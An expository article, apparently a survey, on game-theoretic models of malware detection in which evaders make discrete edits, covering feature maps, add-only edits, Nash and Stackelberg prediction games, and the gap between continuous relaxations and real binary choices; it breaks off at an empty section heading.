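# Equilibria in Malware Detection Games When Evaders Make Discrete Edits

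## The detector, the evader and the edits available to each

A malware detection game is a mathematical model of the contest between a classifier that labels programs as malicious or benign and an adversary who wants malicious programs to pass as benign. Malware, short for malicious software, includes programs that steal data, encrypt files for ransom or take over a computer. Older antivirus products compared each file with a database of signatures, patterns that analysts had extracted from known malware, so they missed new malware. The volume of new files made that approach hard to sustain. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted about 33 million unique malicious files in 2020. Machine learning offered an alternative, in which an algorithm infers a rule from many labelled files that extends to new files.

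A malware writer can find a learned classifier's mistakes by changing a file, checking or guessing how the classifier will label the new version, and changing it again. Here the *detector* is the classifier and, in discussions of the game, also the player who chooses it. The *evader* is the player who edits malware so that the detector labels it benign. An *edit* is one discrete change to a program, such as adding a function call, appending bytes or inserting a block of code.

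### How a program becomes a vector

Classifiers take numbers as input, so a *feature map* first turns each program into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Windows programs, for example, are stored in the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides a PE file into three parts: headers that govern how the operating system loads the file, sections that hold code and data, and leftover bytes that are never loaded into memory. The sections include an import table, which lists the functions that the program borrows from Windows or other software. A program needs these functions, known as API (application programming interface) calls, to open a file or send data over a network.

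Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, built a detector on these calls alone. They found 22,761 distinct API calls in roughly 55,000 PE files and gave each call a position in the vector. Each entry is a *binary feature*, which is 1 if the program contains the call and 0 if it does not. The vector does not record the order of the calls or what the program does with them, so very different programs can have the same vector.

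Drebin, a detector for Android apps, uses the same kind of vector with a wider range of entries, including the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code. For PDF documents, the bits can stand for structural paths. A PDF file is a tree of nested objects, and a structural path is the route from the root to one of them. Each bit records whether the document contains a particular path. MalConv, a neural network for Windows files, takes the raw file as input, up to about two million bytes, instead of a hand-made list of features. The network first converts each byte into a short vector of real numbers, but the evader's choices are still discrete because each byte must be a whole number from 0 to 255.

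In each case, the classifier computes a score from the vector and labels the program malicious if the score reaches a threshold. One can read the score as the probability that the program is malicious.

### What an edit must leave intact

Programs tolerate small changes less well than photographs, which survive a slight change to every pixel. Ling and colleagues set three conditions for a successful edit: the file must still follow its format, it must still run, and it must still do its harm. An edit can meet one condition and fail the next. Flipping one byte in a data section usually breaks no rule of the PE format, but the program may crash when it loads the damaged data. A program that runs without trouble may still have lost its malicious behaviour. On Android, an app must declare its permissions in a file called the manifest, and Li and colleagues point out that deleting a permission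 there causes an error when the app runs.

Whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every pair. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts an edited program as equivalent to the original if it passes every test in a chosen suite. This standard is practical but fallible. Ling and colleagues complain that most published attacks are claimed to preserve behaviour but are checked for this only in a limited way.

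These constraints explain why *add-only edits* are popular. They can change features from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Adding an import that the program never uses leaves the existing code unchanged, whereas removing an import the code depends on breaks the program.

### What each player wants

The detector chooses the parameters θ of a classifier, and the evader chooses an edited version of each piece of malware. A payoff function gives each player a number for every combination of choices.

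The simplest payoff is the classifier's loss on malware, which grows as the classifier becomes more confident that the malware is benign. If the detector tries to minimize this loss and the evader tries to maximize it, the game is *zero-sum*, because each side gains exactly what the other loses. Al-Dujaili and colleagues train their classifier on this basis. For any θ, they find the edited version of each malware sample that produces the highest loss, average those losses, and look for the θ that minimizes the average. They also train on benign programs, using the ordinary loss and no edits, because the developers of those programs don't want them to look malicious.

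The interests of a detector and an evader are seldom exactly opposed. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied spam filtering and gave each side its own loss function. The filter owner's loss weights each error by its importance, so losing a legitimate business email can count far more than letting a spam message through. The sender's loss has its own weights for undesired classifications and also rises as the messages depart from their original form. Games in which the payoffs need not sum to zero are called *general-sum*. A detector that treats such a game as zero-sum prepares for an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible. Because the actual opponent wants profit, the detector may give up accuracy for protection it does not need.

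A malware evader cannot influence how the detector labels benign programs, so it ranks its edits the same way whether or not its payoff includes false alarms. False alarms alone therefore do not make the game general-sum in any way that matters. The penalty the evader incurs for editing matters more, at least when the detector moves first, because the detector can then choose a classifier that makes the penalty for evading larger than the gain.

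### Strategies and equilibria

A *pure strategy* is a single choice, such as one classifier or one edited program. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws at random. A *best response* is a player's best strategy against a fixed strategy of the opponent. Several strategies may tie for best, and Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, calls the set of all best responses the player's rational reaction set.

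Suppose the detector has two classifiers, A and B, and the evader has two edits, one of which gets past only A and the other only B. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the evader would switch to the edit that gets past the current classifier, and the detector would then switch to the classifier that catches that edit. If both players choose at random with equal odds, half of the attempts succeed on average, and neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A pair of strategies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*.

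*Exploitability* measures the distance from equilibrium as the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses. If the detector always uses A and the evader always uses the edit that beats A, the detector could cut the chance of evasion from 1 to 0 by switching, while the evader has nothing to gain, so the exploitability is 1. At the equal-odds equilibrium it is 0. The *evasion rate*, which experiments usually report, is the share of malware samples that a given attack gets past a given detector. A low evasion rate against a weak attack is little evidence of low exploitability.

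Nash equilibrium suits players who choose without seeing each other's choice. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other, the follower, will observe it and best-respond. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower learns the probabilities but not which action is drawn.

The order of moves can change the outcome a good deal. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a small game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

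| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader should play a, which gives the leader more than b against either reply. The follower, expecting a, plays c, and both receive 1. If the leader can instead commit in advance, committing to b makes d the follower's best reply and gives the leader 2. If the leader commits to mixing a and b with equal odds, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie by playing d. The leader doesn't have to rely on that tie-break, because playing b slightly more than half the time makes d strictly better for the follower and lowers the leader's average only slightly.

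This gap disappears in finite zero-sum games, where, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide. That result depends on mixed strategies. In the example with classifiers A and B, a detector that commits to using each with equal probability limits the evader to a success rate of one half, as in the Nash equilibrium. But a vendor that ships a single fixed classifier loses every time to an evader who can inspect it.

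### Which order of moves fits which deployment

Brückner bases the order of moves on how an email filter operates, and the same reasoning applies to malware. If a filter runs on users' own computers and is updated periodically, senders can study it between updates, so the filter is the leader in a Stackelberg game. Antivirus software on a personal computer is in a similar position, because an evader can get a copy and test edits against it until the next update. Simultaneous play suits cases where neither side has time to observe and react. Brückner's example is a filter on outgoing mail, where a sender who guesses wrong loses the account. A malware detector is closer to this case if it runs only on a vendor's servers and outsiders cannot query it freely.

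The detector can also move last, if it can collect the evader's new files before it trains, even without labels. The evader's move is then already fixed, and the detector faces a statistical problem of learning from data whose distribution has shifted. In practice the two sides keep responding to each other for years. Brückner treats this as a sequence of separate games, on the ground that spammers want a profit from every campaign and will not sacrifice one to benefit the next.

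Brückner and colleagues consider the Stackelberg assumption of a fully informed adversary pessimistic in most settings, since companies do not publish their defences in full. Pierazzi and colleagues adopt it anyway, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Nash play in a simultaneous game assumes that the evader can work out what the detector will do, which requires knowing the detector's payoffs, whereas a Stackelberg follower only has to observe the leader's strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues find the Nash assumption much harder to justify in practice. The Stackelberg model is the more natural starting point for a product that anyone can buy and test.

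### Counting the add-only choices

Let x be the binary vector of a piece of malware, with m features. Under add-only edits the evader may choose any binary vector that keeps every 1 in x. Al-Dujaili and colleagues write this set as S(x):

S(x) = { x̄ ∈ {0,1}^m : x ∧ x̄ = x }

The symbol ∧ means "and", applied position by position, so the condition holds exactly when x̄ has a 1 wherever x has one. The evader can keep each 0 in x or change it to a 1, but must keep every 1. If x has k 1s, the evader therefore has 2^(m − k) choices, including changing nothing.

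With three features, the malware [1,0,0] has two free positions, so it has four versions: [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. The malware [0,1,1] has one free position and two versions, [0,1,1] and [1,1,1]. The evader can turn either sample into [1,1,1], and the detector must then give both the same label, however different the underlying programs are.

The evader can easily check four versions one by one, but a program that contains 100 of the 22,761 API calls has 2^22,661 versions, a number with more than 6,800 digits. The set is finite, so a best response exists, but nobody can find it by listing every version.

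### Three sets of choices

The set S(x) is a *discrete feature-space set*. It belongs to a *feature-space model*, in which the evader changes the feature vector directly under simple constraints, on the assumption that every permitted vector corresponds to a program.

The evader is limited to the *realizable set*, the feature vectors of all working programs it can make from the original malware. Nobody can write this set as a formula. The feature map from programs to vectors generally has no inverse, so knowing the desired vector doesn't tell the evader how to build a program that has it. Pierazzi and colleagues picture the vectors that satisfy every practical constraint as separate islands inside the larger region that the feature-space constraints allow.

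Suppose that in the three-feature example no working program can use the second API call without also importing the third. Then [1,1,0] is in S(x) but not in the realizable set, which shrinks to three versions. The realizable set can also include vectors outside S(x). If the evader rewrites the malware so that the first call no longer appears, a vector such as [0,0,1] becomes realizable, although the add-only model forbids it. The two sets may therefore overlap without either containing the other. This is more likely because real edits produce *side-effect features*, which are unintended changes that keep the program valid.

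A *continuous relaxation* replaces a set of discrete choices with a continuous set that contains it. For add-only edits, each free position may take any value from 0 to 1, while the original 1s stay fixed. The four versions of [1,0,0] become the corners of a square, and the relaxation adds all the points between them, including [1, 0.5, 0.5], which would describe a program that half-contains two API calls. Some formulations relax further, such as the bounds Li and colleagues give for binary features, which let every entry take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxed set is then the whole cube, so it allows removals as well.

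Relaxation lets an algorithm follow the gradient, the direction in which the evader's payoff rises fastest, instead of searching a very long list of discrete choices. Standard equilibrium theorems also require continuous sets of this kind. Brückner and colleagues, for example, assume convex, compact action sets. However, the best point in the relaxed set may not correspond to any program. The *relaxation gap* is the difference between the evader's best result in the relaxed set and its best result in the discrete set. It is never negative, because the relaxed set contains every discrete choice. The relaxed set may not contain every realizable choice, so a relaxed model can understate the evader's power by leaving out edits that a real evader can make, as well as overstate it by admitting impossible vectors.

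How much does an analysis lose by replacing the realizable set with a continuous relaxation? Can one define and compute equilibria for discrete edits without the relaxation?

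## Why the classical equilibrium results need continuous, convex choices

Brückner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in their Nash prediction game for a broad class of spam filters and spammers, and they give conditions under which it is unique. Both players move at the same time, and each knows the other's cost function and available choices. The proofs also assume that the evader can move continuously through the feature space, which an evader limited to discrete edits cannot do.

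### The Nash prediction game

The detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the file malicious if the total is positive. For weights w and a feature vector z, this total is the score w·z. The game starts from n training files with feature vectors xᵢ and labels yᵢ, where +1 means malicious and −1 means benign. The detector chooses w, and the evader replaces each xᵢ with an edited vector zᵢ. Each player minimizes a cost:

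detector's cost = Σᵢ dᵢ ℓ_D(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_D Ω_D(w)

evader's cost = Σᵢ eᵢ ℓ_E(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_E Ω_E(x, z)

Each ℓ is a loss on a single file. The factors dᵢ and eᵢ, which add up to 1 for each player, set how much file i matters to the detector and to the evader. Each Ω is a *regularizer*, a penalty on the player's own choice, and ρ_D and ρ_E scale the two penalties. In the versions that Brückner and colleagues test, the detector's penalty is half the squared length of w, which discourages fitting the training files too closely. The evader's penalty is half the squared distance between xᵢ and zᵢ, averaged over the files, and represents the effort of editing. The evader formally controls the benign files too, because the model merges all email senders into one player.

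The existence result has three conditions:

- Each loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph.
- Each regularizer is twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola.
- Each player's set of choices is non-empty, compact and convex. A compact set is closed and bounded, and a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its members.

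Under these conditions the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, by a standard theorem on continuous games. Strong convexity gives each player exactly one best response to any strategy of the opponent. Since the costs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, that best response changes continuously with the opponent's strategy. The map that sends each pair of strategies to the pair of best responses is therefore a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map has at least one fixed point, and a fixed point of this map is a Nash equilibrium.

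A single equilibrium is more useful than several, because two players who aim for different equilibria may both do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) published a uniqueness theorem in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, but Kanzow later found a flaw in its proof. The corrected theorem requires the two losses to have the same second derivative and the product of ρ_D and ρ_E to be large enough. Together with a technical condition on the cost factors, these requirements make the combined gradient of both players' costs *strictly monotone*, meaning that between any two different pairs of strategies, the change in the gradient has a positive inner product with the change in strategies. Two different equilibria would violate this inequality, so there can be at most one.

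*Nash logistic regression* is the version of the game in which the detector's loss is log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) and the evader's is log(1 + exp(w·zᵢ)). Its equilibrium is unique if

ρ_D ρ_E ≥ n Σᵢ dᵢeᵢ.

When all files matter equally, the right-hand side is 1. If edits carry little penalty, so that ρ_E is small, the detector needs a heavier penalty on its weights to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Brückner and colleagues violated it by a factor of up to four, their algorithms still reached the same equilibrium from every random start. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

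### Three quarters of an API call

Consider one malware file and one API call that it does not yet contain. Let u be 1 if the evader adds the call and 0 if not, and suppose that the detector's score is 1 − 2u. The file looks malicious without the call and benign with it. With the logistic loss and an editing penalty of u²/2, the evader's cost is

log(1 + exp(1 − 2u)) + u²/2.

If u may take any value from 0 to 1, the minimum lies where the derivative is zero, at u of about 0.75.

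| Evader's choice | Evader's cost | Detector's loss on the file |
|---|---|---|
| No call (u = 0) | 1.313 | 0.313 |
| Relaxed optimum (u ≈ 0.75) | 0.755 | 0.977 |
| Whole call (u = 1) | 0.813 | 1.313 |

The model therefore predicts that the evader will add three quarters of an API call. The real evader can add only 0 or 1 calls, and adds 1. The detector's loss is 1.313 instead of the predicted 0.977, even though the relaxation gap is only about 0.058.

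Brückner and colleagues recognize that requiring convex sets may be restrictive for binary features. They expect that relaxing the evader's set will typically make the detector more defensive than it should be, though less so than a worst-case strategy. In the example, however, relaxation understates the damage to the detector, at least when the detector is fixed. In a zero-sum game, relaxation can only overstate the damage, because the evader's gain is the detector's loss. The example is not zero-sum, because editing also reduces the evader's payoff. Having to add a whole call leaves the evader slightly worse off than in the relaxed model, and it leaves the detector worse off too.

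A heavier editing penalty reverses the error. With a penalty of 1.1u², the relaxed optimum is about 0.47 of a call, but the real evader adds nothing because its total loss would be 1.413 with a whole call and 1.313 with none. The relaxation therefore predicts a detector loss of about 0.66, when the actual loss is only 0.313. The relaxation gap vanishes when the relaxed optimum is always 0 or 1, as when the evader's total loss is linear in u, but a strongly convex editing penalty tends to move the optimum between those values.

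### Where the proofs fail for a finite set of edits

The detector now also chooses, picking any weight w from −2 to 0 for its score 1 + wu. There is also one benign file, which contains the call and is not edited by anyone. The detector's cost is the logistic loss on the benign file, plus twice the logistic loss on the malware, plus w²/20. The evader's cost is still log(1 + exp(1 + wu)) + u²/2. This game meets every condition of the existence result except convexity of the evader's choice set, which is {0, 1}.

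Suppose the malware lacks the call. The weight then affects only the benign file's score, so the detector chooses w = −2 to make that file look as benign as possible. The evader then does better by adding the call, which reduces its loss from 1.313 to 0.813. But once the malware contains the call, the detector cannot tell the two files apart, and because it counts missed malware double, it raises w to about −0.27. The call now helps the evader so little that adding it gives a loss of 1.625, so the evader leaves it out. The cycle then repeats, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

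If u can take any value from 0 to 1, an equilibrium exists where w is about −0.91 and the evader adds about 0.56 of a call. If u must be 0 or 1, the evader's best response is to add the call when w is below about −0.77 and leave it out when w is above that. This jump from 1 to 0 makes the best response discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. At the switching point, the two choices tie. Strong convexity rules out ties on a convex set, because the midpoint between two tied choices would be better for the evader than either, but the set {0, 1} does not contain the midpoint 0.5. Letting the evader choose between 0 and 1 at random could restore an equilibrium, but the evader would still add either a whole call or none each time.

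The uniqueness proof fails for a related reason. It relies on the fact that, at a best response in a convex set, no small permitted move lowers the cost. At w = −2, the discrete evader's best response is the whole call (u = 1), but the derivative of its cost there is about 0.46, so a slightly smaller u would lower the cost if it were allowed. The proof therefore rules out a second equilibrium only among pairs that satisfy the gradient conditions, and an equilibrium of the discrete game need not satisfy them.

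Both of Brückner and colleagues' algorithms also depend on convexity. The first minimizes a weighted form of exploitability. At each step it computes both players' best responses and moves each player part of the way towards them. Convexity ensures that this intermediate point is a permitted choice, but it is not permitted when a player can only add a call or leave it out. The second algorithm follows the gradients and, whenever a step leaves the permitted set, returns to the nearest point in it. One could run either algorithm on the relaxed game and round the result, but the convergence proofs do not cover the rounded strategies.

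### The spam experiments

Spam filters use binary features too, so Brückner and colleagues faced the same problem in their experiments. They turned each email into a vector with one binary entry for each term that occurred more than once in the collection, up to 582,100 entries. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which converted these vectors to real-valued coordinates, one for each training email. They "notionally" restricted the evader to a ball in this new space, and remarked that a large enough radius leaves the evader effectively unbounded.

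PCA changes the coordinates but does not make the set of emails continuous. A fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many binary vectors, so only finitely many points in the ball correspond to emails, while the equilibrium may lie anywhere in the ball. To carry out its equilibrium strategy, a spammer would have to find an email at the chosen point, which the authors call a pre-image problem. This problem has no solution when the point lies between emails, although the authors note that it typically has several.

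The classifiers were first tested against a simulated spammer. The detector trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and the evader computed its equilibrium transformation on a separate sample of the same size. This was repeated 100 times on each of four email collections, which came from an email provider, public mailing lists, the researchers' own mail and the public benchmark TREC 2007. The reported score is the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags).

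| Collection | Logistic regression, unchanged email | Logistic regression, transformed email | Nash logistic regression, unchanged email | Nash logistic regression, transformed email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash classifier does better on transformed email in every collection and slightly worse on unchanged email. For the email provider, it gains 0.013 if the spammer plays the equilibrium and loses 0.033 if the spammer changes nothing. A Nash version of the support vector machine (SVM), another standard linear classifier, also beat its ordinary counterpart on all the transformed collections. The test shows that the Nash classifiers withstand the opponent they were built for, but the transformed emails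 are points in the relaxed space, and the test doesn't show that a spammer could send them.

The edits are large. Against Nash logistic regression, the simulated spammer adds between 8.6 and 24.3 words to the average spam message, depending on the collection, and deletes between 10.9 and 31.2. Legitimate messages gain at most about one word and lose at most about one. These totals are sums of the increases and decreases in the word entries, so 20 additions could be 20 whole words or 80 quarter-words. The deletions matter for malware because an evader limited to add-only edits could make none of them, and in the provider's collection they outnumber the additions.

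The comparison on later emails is stronger evidence because real senders wrote those messages. The classifiers were trained on the oldest emails in each collection, and the rest were split into 20 consecutive blocks, which gave 80 comparisons in all. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and worse in 5. It was better than the ordinary SVM in 57 and worse in 8. The Nash SVM was better than ordinary logistic regression in 71 and worse in 2, and better than the ordinary SVM in 65 and worse in 2. Both Nash classifiers also clearly outperformed a zero-sum classifier designed for a spammer who deletes up to 25 words per message. Their advantage was slight on TREC 2007, which covers only a short period, and it shrank as the training set grew. Training them took up to 150 times as long as training the ordinary classifiers.

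Email is close to the best case for a continuous relaxation. A spammer can add or remove most words without ruining the message, so a real email often lies near the model's solution, whereas a program with an instruction missing may not run at all. The result on later emails supports the model of the evader less than it first appears to, because a classifier can benefit from being trained against roughly the right kind of change even if it predicts the individual edits badly. The evader's editing penalty could not be estimated from recent emails, where it had almost no effect on the F-measure, and was fixed at a value that generally worked well.

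### When the detector commits first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) keeps the same costs but makes the detector the Stackelberg leader. The detector must solve a *bilevel program*, an optimization problem whose constraints include another optimization problem, here the evader's. Such problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. In the model, an evader with several best responses chooses the one that hurts the detector most.

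A common way to solve a bilevel program is to replace the inner problem with its *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*. These are equations and inequalities involving derivatives that hold at the minimum of a smooth constrained problem if its constraints are well behaved. When the problem is convex, any point that satisfies them is a minimum. Replacing the inner problem turns the two-level problem into a single one, in which the solver adjusts both players' variables at once.

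This replacement fails for a binary choice. The restriction to 0 and 1 can be written as a smooth equation, u(1 − u) = 0, but the resulting KKT conditions hold at both u = 0 and u = 1 whatever the evader's objective, because the constraint's Lagrange multiplier can balance any slope. The conditions therefore confirm that a choice is permitted but don't show which choice is better for the evader.

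Brückner and Scheffer see the main difficulty in the requirement that each edited vector come from an actual email, because it generally prevents the evader's reply from varying smoothly with w. Their central theorem removes this requirement. It assumes that the evader's loss is convex and continuously differentiable and that the feature map is surjective onto the space of real vectors, meaning that every vector is the image of some input. The evader's problem then has no constraints, and setting its gradient to zero gives a single reply:

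zᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n/ρ_E) eᵢ ℓ′_E(w·zᵢ, yᵢ).

Here ℓ′_E is the derivative of the evader's loss with respect to the score. With τ at about −0.376 and w at −2, the formula gives 0.75, as in the API call example. Substituting the formula into the detector's cost leaves a single smooth optimization problem, for which standard solvers can efficiently find a local optimum.

No feature map on programs can be surjective in this sense. Programs are finite strings of bytes, so they can all be listed in a sequence, and no such list can contain every vector of real numbers. The binary word vectors in the paper's experiments fail the condition for the same reason. The formula allows negative feature values as well as fractional ones. If a feature is absent and has a positive weight, an evader who wants a lower score moves it below zero, to a negative quantity of a word. With the logistic loss,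 τᵢ is never zero, so the evader changes every feature with a non-zero weight in every file. A real evader would make a few whole edits to some files and leave others alone.

Even so, the resulting filters performed well. In the same kind of test on later emails, the logistic version of the Stackelberg game beat logistic regression in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. It was about level with Nash logistic regression, with 16 wins and 14 losses. A simpler version, in which the evader's loss is the score itself, helps explain how a model with impossible edits can produce a good filter. Brückner and Scheffer show that if the detector uses the standard SVM loss, this simpler game reduces to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins, which is designed to keep spam further from the decision boundary than legitimate mail. Spam varies more than legitimate mail, which can justify the extra margin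 without any assumption about which edits evaders make.

### Later Stackelberg prediction games

Researchers have since made these games faster to solve and relaxed some of their assumptions, but in most cases the evader still chooses real numbers. One line of work gives both players squared losses. It includes *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021), *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) and Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. The evader wants the score of x to approach a target t and pays γ times the squared distance that it moves the vector. Its best response changes the score to

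(w·x + αt) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ.

The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the target, and larger weights bring it closer to the target. Wei and colleagues use this formula to turn the game into a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. They find its global optimum, whereas the 2011 work found only a local one. They name malware detection as an application, but the formula holds only if the evader can choose any real vector. An evader with finitely many edits can reach only finitely many scores, and the weighted average will usually not be one of them.

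The KKT method also still requires its classical conditions. *Riemannian Manifold Learning for Stackelberg Games with Neural Flow Representations* (2025) requires the follower's problem to be convex and differentiable and to meet Slater's condition, which means that some feasible point satisfies the inequality constraints strictly.

In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop convexity and allow the evader several best responses. They also skip the PCA step and keep the data in its original space. Their evader chooses the parameters of a probability distribution from which it draws its data. This could have accommodated whole words, since a distribution over 0 and 1 has a continuous parameter even though each draw is discrete. But the solution method needs functions that are twice continuously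 differentiable, so they replace the distribution of binary data with a continuous approximation. They say that continuous variables make the algorithms easier to scale up.

A year later, *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) addressed the unrealistic data that such an evader can produce. The paper represents a spam message as a vector of 128 real numbers and compares two ways of changing the message. A sensible rewording had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original (1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction) and gave the evader a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of 0.735 but a lower loss, 0.443, so an unrestricted evader would send the gibberish. The paper rules this out by requiring a minimum similarity, for instance 0.9, but the evader may still choose any real vector that is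 similar enough, even if no message corresponds to it. For malware, similarity is a poor test of whether the program still works, because a file that differs from the original by one byte may crash.

The Stackelberg approach removes one use of convexity. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, note that proofs of Nash equilibrium for neural networks assume convex sets of probability distributions or functions, which a network with a fixed structure does not provide. They prove instead that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the network commits first, although their evader still moves within a continuous ball around each input. In the zero-sum case, an equilibrium also exists when the evader chooses from a finite set of edits. For each version of a file, the detector's loss varies continuously with its parameters,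 and so does the largest of finitely many such losses. If the parameters range over a closed and bounded set, some choice of them minimizes the average of these worst-case losses. That choice is an optimal commitment and requires no relaxation to exist, but computing it still means finding the worst edit for each file among far too many to list.

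## What happens when binary features are relaxed and rounded

To avoid checking every version of a file, most methods let each free feature take any value from 0 to 1, follow the gradient to a point with a high payoff, and round that point to a vector of 0s and 1s. The relaxed search may find a point with a higher payoff than any vector of 0s and 1s can reach, and the rounding may miss edits that would have worked.

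### When the relaxation is exact

Let S be the finite set of feature vectors the evader can choose from, R a relaxed set that contains S, and f the evader's payoff. Then

max f over S ≤ max f over R,

because the best vector in S also belongs to R. The relaxation gap is the difference between the two sides.

The gap is zero if f is convex and R is the *convex hull* of S, the smallest convex set that contains S. Every point r in the hull is a weighted average of vectors in S, so r = Σᵢ λᵢsᵢ, where the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Convexity then gives

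f(r) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ f(sᵢ) ≤ max f over S,

so no fractional point can beat the best whole one.

A linear detector with the usual logistic loss meets the condition on f. Its score is w·z plus a constant, and its loss on malware, log(1 + exp(−score)), is convex in the score and therefore in z. If the game is zero-sum, this loss is also the evader's payoff. For add-only edits, the usual relaxed set is the convex hull, so the relaxation is exact. The evader's best response is to add every absent feature that has a negative weight. Suppose a file scores 4 and lacks four API calls with weights −3, −2, −1 and +1. The evader adds the first three, which lowers the score to −2.

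A limit of k added features keeps the relaxation exact if k is a whole number. The relaxed set then contains every vector whose free entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most k. No corner of this set has a fractional entry. If a point has exactly one fractional entry, its free entries cannot add up to k, so that entry can move slightly up or down. If it has several, one can rise while another falls by the same amount. Either way, the point lies midway between two other points of the set, so it is not a corner. Every corner is therefore a real choice, and the relaxed set is the convex hull of those choices. With k = 2, the evader adds the calls with weights −3 and −2, and the file scores −1. If the limit were 2.5, the relaxed evader would also add half of the third call and reach −1.5, while the real evader would stay at −1. A byte limit can also make the relaxation inexact, because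 the relaxed evader can use its last bytes on part of an edit.

The condition on R can fail even for a linear detector. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* that when features record short sequences of API calls, inserting one call changes several features. Suppose an insertion switches on three such features together, with weights +1, −3 and +3. The evader can either leave the call out, which doesn't change the score, or insert it, which raises the score by 1. The convex hull of these two choices is a line segment, but a relaxation that treats the features as independent replaces it with a cube, which lets the evader switch on only the feature with weight −3 and lower the score by 3.

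### Existence and exactness need opposite curvature

The classical existence results require a payoff that is concave in the player's own move (equivalently, a convex cost), while the exactness result above requires a convex payoff. A function can be both concave and convex only if it is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, because its value at any weighted average of two points must equal the same weighted average of its values at those points.

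The evader's payoff is affine if the detector is linear and the evader minimizes the score plus a fixed penalty for each added feature. The relaxed game then has the curvature needed to guarantee a pure equilibrium, and there is no relaxation gap. Small changes to the model can remove either property. A squared editing penalty makes the payoff concave and can make the optimum fractional, as in the example of three quarters of an API call. The strongly convex penalty in Brückner and colleagues' existence proof excludes the affine case. Replacing the score with the detector's logistic loss makes the payoff convex, which keeps the gap at zero but removes the guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists.

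Both conditions are sufficient for a zero gap, but neither is necessary. For example, an evader that minimizes log(1 + exp(score)) has a concave payoff, but without an editing penalty it still does best by getting the lowest score it can. A linear score over the hull is lowest at a corner, so the gap is still zero.

Neural networks offer no such protection. Many of them consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs are enough to produce the score

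s(u) = 2|u − 0.5| − 0.5,

where u is 1 if the evader adds a certain call and 0 if not. The detector flags the file when the score is positive. Both real choices score 0.5, so the detector catches the malware with or without the call. At u = 0.5 the score is −0.5 and the imaginary file gets through. If the evader's payoff is −s(u), the relaxation gap is 1, and the relaxed model predicts certain evasion of a detector that no available edit can evade.

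The payoff −s(u) is concave, as the existence results require. Negating the score, to 0.5 − 2|u − 0.5|, makes the payoff convex. Both binary choices, u = 0 and u = 1, then score −0.5 and evade, while the midpoint scores 0.5. The relaxation is exact because the evader's best relaxed choice is already binary.

*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is designed to make the evader's relaxed problem concave. It pairs an Android malware detector with a second network that flags feature vectors unlike those it was trained on. The evader maximizes the malware detector's loss minus a multiple of the second network's output. Because the second network is convex in its input, subtracting its output adds a concave term to the payoff. If the malware detector is smooth enough, the payoff can become concave, and gradient ascent can then reach the highest point of the relaxed set instead of stopping at a lower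 peak. But that point may be fractional, as it is in the ReLU example, and a gradient attack still has to round it. The concavity supports a proof that the relaxed search converges, but it doesn't show which binary vector is best.

### A fractional feature is not a lottery

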